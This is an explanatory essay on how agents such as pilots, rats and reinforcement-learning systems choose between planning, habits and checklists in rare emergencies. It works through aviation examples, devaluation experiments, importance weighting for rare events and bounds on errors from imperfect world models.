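# Planning, Habits and Checklists: How Agents Should Handle Rare, High-Stakes Events

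## What are planning, habits and checklists, and what makes an event rare?

In decision research, an agent is anything that perceives its situation and acts on it, such as a person, a rat, a robot or a computer program. Most situations an agent meets resemble ones it has met often, but a few do not, and some of those are dangerous. The agent can then plan, which means predicting the results of several actions and picking the best, or it can carry out a stored response, which is one settled before the event began. Habits and written checklists are both stored responses. Psychologists have argued about planning and habit since the first half of the twentieth century, and computer scientists have since defined both exactly. People in aviation have had to develop working rules for choosing between planning and stored responses, because a pilot in an emergency needs to know whether to think or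 to follow a procedure.

If a light aircraft's only engine stops at 3,000 feet, the aircraft glides down at roughly 700 feet a minute, which gives the pilot about four minutes. A pilot who has practised this many times lowers the nose out of habit to hold gliding speed, before thinking about why. The pilot may also work through the checklist for an engine failure in flight: change fuel tanks, apply carburettor heat, check the ignition, try a restart. Or the pilot may plan by reasoning about the situation. The aircraft stood outside in heavy rain last night and the engine ran roughly before it quit, which suggests water in the fuel, perhaps in only one tank. The wind is from the west, so the pilot can't reach the airport but can reach the long field beyond the road. A good pilot would probably do all three within the four minutes, but they rely on different kinds of knowledge and go wrong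 in different ways.

### What a planner computes and what a habit stores

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward, supplies the standard vocabulary. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, sets it out as follows. A state *s* is the situation the agent is in, an action *a* is something it can do there, and a reward *r* is a number for how good or bad the immediate result is. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

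Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, and V(s′) is the reward expected from s′ onwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

A model-based agent learns the ingredients on the right-hand side, that is, what leads to what and what each result is worth. Together these make up its world model, and it works out Q from them when it has to choose. A model-free agent has no such model. It stores Q itself, one number for each action in each state, and corrects the number after every experience:

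Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent got (including the best stored value available in the next state) and what it expected. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the stored value.

A rat in a box with a lever and a food tray faces a decision tree small enough to work through by hand. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses this setup, in which pressing the lever and then going to the tray earns a reward of 1, and any other order earns nothing. The experimenter later poisons the food, so its reward drops to −1. Suppose γ is 0.9, each trial ends when the rat has eaten or made a wrong move, and the rat is outside the box when the food makes it ill.

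| State | Action | What follows | Value before poisoning | Value after, computed from a model | Value after, as stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray empty | Press lever | Pellet drops into tray | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tray empty | Go to tray | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pellet in tray | Go to tray | Rat eats pellet | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Pellet in tray | Press lever | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner changes one entry in its model, the worth of a pellet. The best thing to do with a poisoned pellet is to leave it, which is worth 0, so the planner now values pressing the lever at 0.9 × 0 = 0. The model-free agent keeps pressing because its value for pressing is still 0.9. That value is a sum of everything that used to follow a press, and Drummond and Niv point out in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that the agent cannot separate the sum into its parts because it never stored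 them. It therefore cannot find the part that the poison has made false, and the value will fall only as the agent presses again and gets bad results.

The same holds when the route to a reward changes but the reward does not. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to the goal. A boulder sometimes blocks only the short path and sometimes blocks both the short and medium paths. An animal with a map of the maze can tell from the boulder's position whether the medium path is still open. A model-free animal learns only that the short path has failed, so it tries the medium path in either case.

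Planning this way takes a lot of computation. With four possible actions at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering more than a million sequences. In Jensen's simulations of an agent crossing a grid beside a cliff, the model-based agent needed less experience to find a good route but much more computing time per attempt. A model-free agent looks up the largest number, which takes almost no time, but it may have needed many trials to get that number right.

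### The devaluation test

A planning rat and a habitual rat both press a lever, so watching a rat press doesn't show which kind of control is at work. The psychologist Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, and that the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. The two accounts lead to different predictions only when the outcome loses its value, so the devaluation test makes the outcome less valuable.

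*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) summarises the classic version, by Adams. Rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removed the lever, paired the food with illness, and afterwards gave the lever back. Rats with moderate training now left it alone, while rats with extensive training kept pressing out of habit, even though they would have refused the food if offered it. Pressing produced no food in this last stage, so the rats could not learn anything new about its outcome, and their behaviour showed what they had learned before. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) adds the necessary control, a second group that gets the same food and illness on separate days. Pressing counts as goal-directed only if it drops relative to that group.

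The amount of repetition needed to form a habit depends on the conditions. In the experiments Bouton reviews, rats that could press a lever throughout long sessions formed a habit after about 360 rewarded responses. Rats that earned food only while a 30-second tone was on were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded responses. They hadn't formed a habit because the food was unpredictable. Only half of the tones brought any, and when every tone did, the habit formed. Bouton's explanation is that an animal stops attending to what it is doing when the result is certain. The rule has exceptions, since habits formed either way when the cue was the lever sliding into the box. Still, the rule bears on emergencies, which are neither frequent nor predictable, so a pilot who has a habit for engine failure formed it in drills.

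The test works less well in people. Tricomi and colleagues found that three days of training made human volunteers insensitive to devaluation while one day did not, but three later attempts failed to reproduce this. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected the method, which was to feed people a snack until they no longer wanted it, because someone who still likes the snack or plans to eat it later would keep working for it deliberately. They instead devalued the outcome by turning it into a loss of money, and tested 107 students. The length of training again made no difference, most participants adjusted their behaviour, and apparent habits were most common when the devaluation had not worked.

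This does not mean that people lack habits. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) note in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* that a person can fail the test because the habit is strong or because deliberate control is weak, and the result looks the same. They describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, who trained people to give set responses to set stimuli and then changed some of the pairings. Longer training led to more slips back to the old response, but only on trials that left little time to prepare, because with more time people overruled the habit. An emergency that allows two seconds to respond is closer to the hurried trials.

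### Do habits store values at all?

Researchers now usually treat "habit" and "model-free" as the same thing, and likewise "goal-directed" and "model-based". This explains why habits are quick, need long training, and persist after the reward is devalued. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, think it is wrong in one important respect. A model-free agent presses a lever because it has a stored estimate of how much reward pressing brings. They want to revive an older view of habit, in which the animal has no such estimate and presses because it has often pressed in this situation before. Reward mattered only at the start, when it gave the animal a reason to press. On this view, model-based and model-free learning would both be goal-directed, since both work with values.

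*Habits without values* (2019) turns this into a computational model in which each action strengthens the tendency to repeat it. The model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation, so the devaluation test cannot distinguish the two accounts. They differ in how a habit changes after bad outcomes. In one simulation by Miller and colleagues, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never, and after 1,000 trials the odds reversed. The value-based part of the agent soon came to prefer B. The habit part continued to favour A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time, because it learns from the agent's choices regardless of reward.

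There is some direct evidence for such a mechanism. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right according to the pitch of a sound. In one region at the back of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, dopamine release tracked how unexpected a movement was given the sound, and the size of the reward had no significant effect on it. Artificially boosting this signal at the moment of choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice later. In the accompanying computer model, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task because it kept repeating its own random choices, but adding the signal to a reward-based learner sped up learning. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) found compatible evidence in people.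 The more often participants had made a choice in training, the stronger the habit, and this kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures of habit. These results make the simple equation hard to defend as a literal description of the brain, though they don't show that every habit forms without values.

Reinforcement learning usually represents a habit as a model-free policy, which remains a useful approximation, but the difference between the two could matter in emergencies. If repetition alone builds habits, a drill can teach a pilot a response that the pilot has never seen succeed in a real failure, but a sloppy drill would teach a sloppy response just as firmly.

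### Why a checklist is not a habit

A checklist is a written sequence of steps, worked out before an event and read during it. Like a habit, it fixes the response in advance, so it doesn't adjust to the current situation. For example, a card that includes the step of switching to a particular fuel tank will still include it when that tank is empty.

Habits and checklists differ in almost every other way. The pilot formed the habit through repetition, whereas engineers and test pilots spent weeks planning the checklist with a model of the aircraft. So a checklist is a product of planning, but by other people at an earlier time. Because it is written down, a pilot can correctly follow a checklist they have never performed, but nobody can have a habit for something they have never done. The situation triggers a habit automatically, even while the pilot is talking to someone. A checklist takes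 more attention, because the pilot has to recognise what has failed, find the right page, read each line and keep their place. That attention is scarce in a busy cockpit, but unlike a habit, reading each step gives the pilot a chance to notice that one makes no sense in the current situation.

A memory item has features of both a checklist and a habit. It is an emergency step that the pilot must perform from memory before reading the checklist, usually because there would be no time to read. The checklist's designers also write the memory items, but whether a step becomes a habit depends on the pilot. Someone who memorized the words for an exam and has performed the step only twice must recall it with effort. After enough practice in the simulator, the pilot may perform it automatically.

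One of these ways of responding can also lead to another. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman give the example of a commuter who habitually checks the traffic report, then uses it to plan the route home. A pilot who reaches for the checklist without being told has the same kind of habit. Arbitration is the process of deciding whether planning or a stored response controls the next action, and the rules proposed for it mostly weigh how reliable each is against the time planning takes.

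### What "rare" can mean

An event is rare if an agent encounters it too seldom to learn a good response from its own experience. The word "rare" also tends to suggest properties unrelated to frequency, and arguments about habits and planning often depend on those properties.

A rare event can still be one that people foresaw. Engine failure is rare, but everyone who designs or flies aircraft knows it can happen, so there are procedures and drills for it. A combination of faults that no designer imagined would have no procedures or drills until someone wrote them, even if it happened every month. An event that is rare in life can also be common in training, since a simulator can stop an engine ten times in an afternoon. Researchers call a situation out of distribution when it is unlike those in which a policy or world model was trained, so an engine failure need not be out of distribution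 for a pilot who has drilled it well.

An event's rarity does not determine how much time there is to respond. If a light aircraft's engine fails at 3,000 feet, the pilot has four minutes. If it fails at 500 feet, just after take-off, the pilot has about forty seconds. The failure is equally rare in both cases, but only the pilot at 3,000 feet has time to consider whether last night's rain caused it.

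Mistakes also differ in whether the agent can undo them. A pilot who switches to the wrong fuel tank can switch back, but one who turns towards the wrong field at 400 feet probably can't recover. When mistakes are reversible, the agent can act to find out what is wrong, and a poor first guess does little harm. An irreversible choice has to be right the first time, which favours thinking longer if there is time and working out the response beforehand if there isn't.

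How rare an event is also depends on whose experience is counted. Suppose a certain failure happens once in 100,000 flying hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year for thirty years flies 24,000 hours and can expect 0.24 such failures, so nearly four in five pilots would retire without meeting one. An airline with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would see about thirty every year. A single pilot can't learn to handle the failure from experience, but the airline can study each case and use a checklist to pass on what it learns to pilots who have never seen one. Cars that all run the same driving program could in principle share their experience even more directly, because one update to the program changes how every car behaves.

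Even pooled records may contain no case of the rarest failures. If a failure happens once in a billion hours, the same airline would wait more than three centuries, on average, for its first case. A designer planning years ahead, or the crew in the air, can only base a response on an understanding of how the aircraft works.

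## Why does trial and error teach rare events badly, and when does a model help?

A model-free agent corrects its stored value for an action only when it takes that action, so it learns slowly about rare situations. Each update closes a fraction α (the learning rate) of the gap between the stored value and the latest result. If the result is always the same, a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the original error remains after n updates.

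Suppose a light aircraft's engine fails at 500 feet and the agent flying it turns back towards the runway. Turning back is worth −100, because the aircraft crashes before reaching the runway. The agent's stored value for this choice starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. One crash moves the value to −10, a second to −19 and a third to about −27. The agent needs 22 crashes to remove 90% of the error, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. If the engine fails on one flight in 100,000, that takes about 2.2 million flights.

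The agent can often choose well before its values are accurate. If landing straight ahead is worth −5 and its stored value also starts at 0, a single crash after turning back makes that choice look worse, and the agent lands straight ahead from then on. But this depends on the starting values. An agent that expected −50 from every action would keep repeating the first one that turned out better than that, and never find out whether another was better still. Jensen notes this weakness in agents that always take the action with the highest stored value.

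A higher learning rate speeds up learning, and at α = 1 the agent learns each result at once. But it then remembers only the latest result, so one lucky return to the runway would erase what it had learned from earlier crashes. No learning rate makes the rare event happen sooner. If one flight in 100,000 has a failure, the agent has a 37% chance of completing its first 100,000 flights without seeing one.

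Emergency responses that take several steps are even slower to learn. In Jensen's simulations, the prediction error first appears at the reward and moves back towards earlier states during training. If a five-step response is rewarded only at the end and all values start at 0, the simplest form of the rule doesn't change the first step's value until the fifth encounter. Variants that update several past states at once reduce this delay. Even late in Jensen's training runs, the agent hadn't learned the values of squares away from its usual route.

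Trial and error also requires the learner to survive its mistakes. A simulated agent that walks off Jensen's cliff loses 100 points and starts again, but the pilot in the example would be unlikely to survive the first of the 22 crashes.

An agent may also forget between encounters. If it keeps its values in a table, the entry for an engine failure stays the same until the next failure. Many modern agents instead use a neural network, which uses the same weights for every situation, so training on ordinary flights can alter the values for the emergency. Suppose ordinary training undoes half of the agent's progress between failures. At a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value then never gets more than about 18% of the way to the correct value, however many failures the agent experiences.

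Value learning can still use data on rare events efficiently. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* finds that temporal difference learning, which estimates each state's value from the value of the next state, needs far less data than averaging the outcomes of whole episodes to reach the same relative accuracy. It can combine episodes in which a rough-running engine stopped with others that began with a stopped engine, so the agent must have seen each part of the sequence, but not all of it in one flight.

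### Practising the emergency more often

A simulator can make the engine fail on every second flight, so the agent can expect to see 22 failures in 44 flights instead of 2.2 million. Failures are then far more common than in real life, and whether this distorts the agent's decisions depends on when it makes them.

Simulating engine failures more often than they happen need not distort a choice made during the emergency. The value of landing ahead after an engine failure depends on what landing ahead leads to, and the formula for that value doesn't include how often engines fail. But the simulator must reproduce the emergency accurately. If fuel problems cause half of real failures but all of the simulated ones, the agent will overrate switching fuel tanks.

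Training on too many emergencies can, however, distort the choices an agent makes before an emergency. Suppose an uneventful flight is worth 10 and a flight with an engine failure is worth −100,000. At the real failure rate of 1 in 100,000, taking off is worth 0.99999 × 10 − 0.00001 × 100,000, or about 9. An agent trained where half of all flights fail would value taking off at about −50,000 and never do it.

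Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each simulated result by the ratio of its real probability to its simulated probability. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built it into temporal difference learning. If ε is the real probability of the rare event and ε̂ is its probability in the simulator, the weights are

w = ε / ε̂ when the event happens

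w = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂) when it doesn't

and in its simplest form the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [w (r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]

In the take-off example, a simulated failure gets a weight of 0.00002 and an uneventful flight a weight of 1.99998. The weighted results are −2 and about 20. Each occurs in half of the simulated flights, so they average about 9, the correct value.

The designer still has to choose a failure rate for the simulator. Frank and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the rate as it learns, so that failures occur in proportion to the size of their contribution to the state's value. Uneventful flights contribute about 10 to the value of taking off and failures contribute −1, so the algorithm would settle on a failure in about one flight in eleven.

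Frank and colleagues tried the algorithm on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The network had no spare routes, so one broken link cut off part of it and brought heavy penalties. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days, and its estimate of the network's value settled quickly. Ordinary temporal difference learning gave erratic estimates and took much longer to reach the same figure. On small artificial problems with a one-in-a-thousand event, the algorithm did better even though the ordinary learner got 2,300 steps for every step the algorithm took.

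These experiments only measured how good a fixed policy was. *FIRE* (2022) uses importance weighting to learn a policy for deciding where to run computing services and where to keep backup copies. If servers failed at their natural rate during training, the system might learn that backups weren't worth the storage cost.

Importance weighting works only if someone knows the real failure rate. If engines in the example actually failed on one flight in 10,000, taking off would be worth about 0, but an agent using the old figure would still value it at 9. Frank and colleagues also assume that the event happens regardless of what the agent does, which is more accurate for a lightning strike than for a stall. Someone must also have foreseen the event to put it in the simulator, and the same is true of simulated driving.

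### Recombining ordinary experience

A planner can sometimes handle an emergency it has never encountered if it has encountered the emergency's components separately. A pilot who has never lost an engine still knows from ordinary flights how fast the aircraft sinks at idle power, how much height it loses in a turn and how much a headwind shortens a glide. The pilot can combine these to predict whether the aircraft will reach a particular field.

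Animals also reuse knowledge in this way. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that explored a maze with no reward in it. When a reward later appeared, they learned the way to it faster than rats that were new to the maze. In another experiment, thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived the rats of salt, those that had earned the solution pressed more, even though the lever now delivered nothing.

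Stored value functions and models can both generalise to new situations, but a theorem in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason a model might do it better. Suppose an agent starts with a set of possible worlds that have the same rewards but different fixed rules about what leads to what, so each world has its own best values. A model-based learner discards every world that conflicts with its observations and keeps the values that belong to the rest. A model-free learner keeps any values from the original set that are consistent with the observed transitions, meaning that the value of each observed action equals its reward plus the best value available in the next state.

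The model-based learner never has more candidate values left than the model-free learner, and sometimes it has fewer. For example, when a model-based learner sees a wall stop the agent in one maze, it can rule out every world in which agents pass through walls, along with the values those worlds imply for other mazes. From the same observation, a model-free learner learns only how the values of the states involved are related. The advantage disappears if the possible worlds include every conceivable set of rules, because then the learner can't use what happens in one place to predict what happens in another.

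Young and colleagues then tested the idea with neural networks in mazes of three by three cells. All agents trained on every possible move in mazes with one wall. The test mazes had two walls, and the agents got varying amounts of data from them. The model-free agent learned values directly from the recorded moves. The model-based agents learned to predict the results of moves, then learned values from imagined experience, which started at a recorded state and ran for one step or ten. An agent failed if it chose wrongly in any cell in most of its 30 runs.

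| Data from the two-wall mazes | Model-free | Model, one step | Model, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only moves from the farthest cell | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

With data only from the path to the goal, the model-free agent went wrong because it had learned in the one-wall mazes that moving up from one cell was always better than moving right. It still preferred up in a maze where the way to the goal was to the right. The model had learned the more useful fact that a wall blocks the agent wherever the wall is.

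The last row of the table is the closest to a new emergency. These agents used their models only to practise beforehand, always starting from a recorded state, so they never practised in the new mazes. Young and colleagues point out that decision-time planning would help, because an agent in a new maze can start predicting from where it is, but they didn't test this.

In larger tests, agents learned as they acted. In randomly generated mazes, and in a grid where the agent had to switch on every button, agents that used a simple learned model did better than agents that replayed stored experience once the task was complex enough. Their lead was greater when data were scarce. In an open grid with no common rules to learn, the model did worse than replay as the grid grew.

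In a task that gave a reward only when every pipe in a row was active at its far end, an agent performed better with some learned models than with a perfect one. The learned models wrongly predicted some reward for getting most of the pipes right, which gave the agent something to work towards. In an emergency, the same kind of error could make a nearly adequate response look safe.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

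In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the case that Young and colleagues left out. They compared five model-free methods with an agent that learned a model and used it to plan when it had to act. The training data came from random movements in 5 to 40 mazes, and the test mazes were new. Only the planner reliably reached its goals, even after training on only five mazes. The model-free methods had all reached a 100% success rate when the maze stayed the same, but they got worse as the test mazes became less like the training ones.

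The planner could also take on a new task without retraining. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of its objective, so the agent fled from a pursuer instead of approaching a location. It fled more successfully than the one model-free method that could attempt the task.

The planner did less well in a familiar environment. With plentiful, good data from two rooms joined by a door, it reached the goal 80% of the time, while the model-free methods reached it 86% to 100% of the time. When no training run passed through the door, the planner's success rate fell to 34%. One model-free method still succeeded every time, because it had learned a map in which distance represented the number of steps between places. The other four succeeded 8% to 26% of the time. Planning also made evaluation about 100 times slower.

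A more recent study is less favourable to learned models. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of experts doing a task, then tested them on a new task with the same physics. They checked that each feature of the situation and each action in the new task, taken separately, fell within the range of the training data, so only the combinations were unfamiliar. Across eight such tasks, current models consistently failed in some way.

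In one training task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In the recordings, the expert always moved towards the block when it was far away. A model can predict those recordings well by assuming that the agent always approaches the block, whatever action it takes. The model did poorly when the new task was to avoid the block, even though this took only ordinary movement. Models that received the exact positions of the objects also got worse, so poor vision doesn't fully explain the failure. The planning test was harsh because the agent carried out 25 steps before it could replan, but Nam and colleagues also found failures when they measured prediction errors separately.

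The studies' results probably differ because of their data. Young and colleagues' small mazes supplied every possible move, and Sobal and colleagues' agents moved at random, so both datasets included many actions in the same situation. Recordings of an expert show mostly what an expert would do. Flight data from an airline would have the same gap. Competent crews don't make steep turns at 500 feet without power, so a model that learned only from their flights might predict such a turn badly. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) cites Young and colleagues for the view that learned models generalise more robustly than policies that react directly. Nam and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage depends on how varied the recorded actions are.

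How well learning transfers can also depend on how the agent represents what it sees. *Before We Adapt* (2026) reports that an agent's learning from one room transferred worst to rooms in shifted positions when its representation used absolute position.

Some model-free agents may contain a world model that nobody built in. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) proved in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that if an agent learns values for a varied enough set of rewards, those values determine a unique and accurate world model. They extracted such a model from an agent that had learned only to reach target positions. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model did nearly as well as possible on goals involving velocity. The proof needs many different rewards, so it wouldn't cover a response drilled for a single purpose.

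### How far a wrong model can mislead

A model can't recombine parts that the agent has never encountered. Ordinary flights provide no data on how an engine runs with water in its fuel, so a model trained only on them has to guess. Planning can make a bad guess worse, because choosing the action with the best predicted result favors actions that the model overrates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 25.

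The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, sets a limit on how wrong a value can be when the agent computes it from an imperfect model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / [2(1 − γ)²]

V is the true value of following a policy from some state, and V̂ is the value according to the model. ε_R is the largest error in any predicted reward. ε_T is the largest sum, for any state, of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities of all possible next states. The planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. The effect of reward errors on the estimated value therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, while the effect of errors in next-state probabilities grows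 with its square.

Lobel and Parr show that this bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. It adds new error at every step, even when earlier errors already account for all the probability. They derive the tightest possible bound and give both bounds for plans with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. If the model predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at each step (ε_T = 0.02), the two bounds are as follows.

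| Steps ahead | Probability the model still has right, at worst | Largest value error, original bound | Largest value error, tight bound | Tight bound as share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.44 | 4% |
| 50 | 61% | 12.3 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 49.5 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 199 | 113 | 57% |

An agent that follows the plan its model rates best can lose up to twice the error in the table, because the model may overestimate the value of that plan and underestimate the value of the truly best one. The error reaches the tight bound when the model wrongly predicts a permanent change, though many real errors would do less harm. In Lobel and Parr's example, the agent actually stays in a state that pays 1 at every step, but the model includes a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that pays nothing.

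The lemma uses the model's largest error in any state, so a model that predicts ordinary flights very well but engine failures badly counts as poor. The survey also gives a version with two sources of error, one from the model's bias and one from the difference between the policy the agent is evaluating and the policy that collected the data. Nam and colleagues' block-avoiding task involves the second source, because the agent had to do the opposite of what the expert did.

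For quantities such as position and speed, how errors grow depends on whether the system magnifies small differences. Suppose a model adds a new error of one foot at each step, and each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2. The total can reach 26 feet after ten steps and 187 feet after twenty. If the multiplier is 0.8 instead, the total never exceeds five feet. Learned models show both patterns. *SmallWorlds* (2025) reports that one model's predictions were fairly accurate at first but its errors then grew exponentially, while the errors of three others changed much less with the length of the forecast. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that long forecasts are especially fragile where conditions change abruptly, which also happens when an engine stops.

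Short forecasts reduce the problem. According to the 2022 survey, some methods that train a policy inside a learned model simulate fewer than ten steps at a time because of squared error growth. An agent can also replan after every step, as Sobal and colleagues' planner usually did, so that each forecast starts from what actually happened. Replanning helps less if the first action is irreversible, such as a turn at low altitude.

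### Repeating one remembered success

When an agent has met a situation only a few times, its stored values have had few corrections and its model may be unreliable. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, Lengyel and Dayan (2007) propose a third option, episodic control, in which the agent remembers a particular sequence of actions that once turned out well and repeats it. In their version, the agent stores a sequence whenever the reward is higher than it expected at the outset. When it later reaches any state in that sequence, it follows the same actions from there. If it remembers several sequences that include that state, it follows the one that earned the most.

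The comparison between episodic control and planning used small decision trees. The agent made two choices in a row, with four actions available each time. Each action led, with unknown probabilities, to one of two, three or four next states, and the final states gave different rewards. One planner made perfect use of the data so far. Another made random calculation errors, which represented the limits of working memory, since a person can't keep track of every branch of a large tree. Episodic control didn't beat the perfect planner, but it beat the error-prone one when the agent had tried each action only a few times, and this advantage lasted longer in trees with more branches.

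Calculation errors do the most harm early in learning. With little data, a sensible planner estimates that all the actions have similar values, so a small error can make the wrong one look best. As data accumulates, the estimates differ more and the same error matters less. Episodic control avoids this calculation.

Lengyel and Dayan didn't simulate a habitual agent in these tests. They rely on earlier work by Daw and colleagues for the claim that such an agent would do even worse with so little data, because it builds its estimates on other estimates that are still wrong. The claim that episodic control beats both planning and habit therefore rests partly on simulation and partly on argument. How long episodic control stays ahead of planning also depends on the size of the calculation errors, which Lengyel and Dayan chose.

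Episodic control improved little with further experience because it relies on single results that may have been lucky. If turning back to the runway works one time in five, a pilot using episodic control who succeeded once would try it again. The agent also needs at least one success to copy. A pilot facing a first engine failure has none and would have to rely on a model or on a response that someone else worked out.

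## When is it worth stopping to plan?

Planning with a model can produce a better response than one learned from experience, but it takes time, and emergencies tend to get worse while the agent thinks. Planning is worthwhile when the expected benefit of a better choice is greater than the expected harm from the delay. Jensen describes the same trade-off in terms of reward, comparing the extra reward expected from planning with the reward the agent could otherwise get in that time.

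Suppose a wrong response costs L. The stored response is right with probability p_stored and takes no time, so its expected loss is (1 − p_stored)L. A plan is right with probability p_plan but takes t seconds to work out, and each second costs c, so its expected loss is (1 − p_plan)L + ct. Planning has the smaller loss when

(p_plan − p_stored) L > ct

Take an error that costs 1,000 and a planner that is right 99% of the time and needs 10 seconds.

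| Stored response is right | Cost of delay per second | Expected loss, stored response | Expected loss, planning | Better choice | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 2 | 50 | 30 | Plan | 20 seconds |
| 95% of the time | 10 | 50 | 110 | Act at once | 4 seconds |
| 60% of the time | 2 | 400 | 30 | Plan | 195 seconds |
| 60% of the time | 10 | 400 | 110 | Plan | 39 seconds |

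Compared with the 95% response, planning prevents four errors in every 100 emergencies, a benefit worth 40 per emergency. This outweighs the loss from a ten-second delay at 2 per second (20 in total), but not at 10 per second (100 in total). Compared with the 60% response, planning would break even at a loss of 39 per second.

The rule doesn't include how often the emergency happens, but rarity matters because it affects both probabilities. It lowers p_stored if the agent has to learn the response from its own experience, though not necessarily if engineers worked the response out. It can also lower p_plan, since a model trained on ordinary flights may be wrong about a rare emergency. If the planner were right only 70% of the time, it would gain 100 per emergency over a stored response that is right 60% of the time, and ten seconds of planning, at a loss of 10 per second, would cancel that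 gain.

Each second of delay rarely does the same amount of harm. A gliding aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute loses about 117 feet during ten seconds of thought. That is 4% of the pilot's height at 3,000 feet but nearly a quarter of it at 500 feet, where the loss may put the only good field out of reach. A safe holding action, if one exists, reduces the harm from each second of delay, while surprise can make a pilot need many more seconds to think.

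Planning also improves the result only when it changes the action. In the example, an agent that always plans is delayed in all 100 emergencies, although the immediate response, which is right 95% of the time, would have been wrong in only five. Suppose a perfect warning signal identified those five, and planning was still right 99% of the time in them. At the higher loss from delay, an agent that planned only after a warning would lose 5.5 per emergency on average, compared with 50 for always acting at once and 110 for always planning. Real agents have no perfect signal, so theories of arbitration differ mainly in what the agent uses instead.

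### Using the more certain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain chooses between a planner and a habit system by comparing how uncertain their estimates are. In their model, each system estimates the value of every action as a probability distribution. For each action, the agent uses the mean from the system with the smaller variance. If the planner's estimate for a lever press has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01, and the habit system's has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.03, the agent uses 0.8. It then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen.

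Uncertainty here means not knowing an action's value, which is different from risk. An action that succeeds half the time is risky, but an agent that knows the 50% figure precisely isn't uncertain about it.

The two systems have different sources of uncertainty. Both start with uncertain estimates, but the planner learns faster because a single observation immediately changes its estimates for every action that could lead to that point. But the planner can't search every branch, so Daw and colleagues add some noise to its estimate at each step of the search, which they don't do to the habit system's stored values.

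In simulations of a rat that presses a lever and then goes to the food tray, the planner's estimates were always more certain than the habit system's early in training. Later, the habit system's estimates became more certain for pressing, which is two steps from the food, while the planner's stayed more certain for going to the tray, which is one step away. When two actions led to two different foods, there was less data on each action, and the planner's estimates stayed more certain for pressing too.

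Rats show a similar pattern. Adams's rats learned only one response and formed a habit after extensive training, but rats that learn two responses for two foods remain sensitive to devaluation. The evidence about going to the tray is weaker, because in the main experiment the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats. Studies of brain damage support the idea of two separate systems. Rats without normal dopamine input to one part of the striatum stay goal-directed however long they train, and rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex act habitually even after moderate training.

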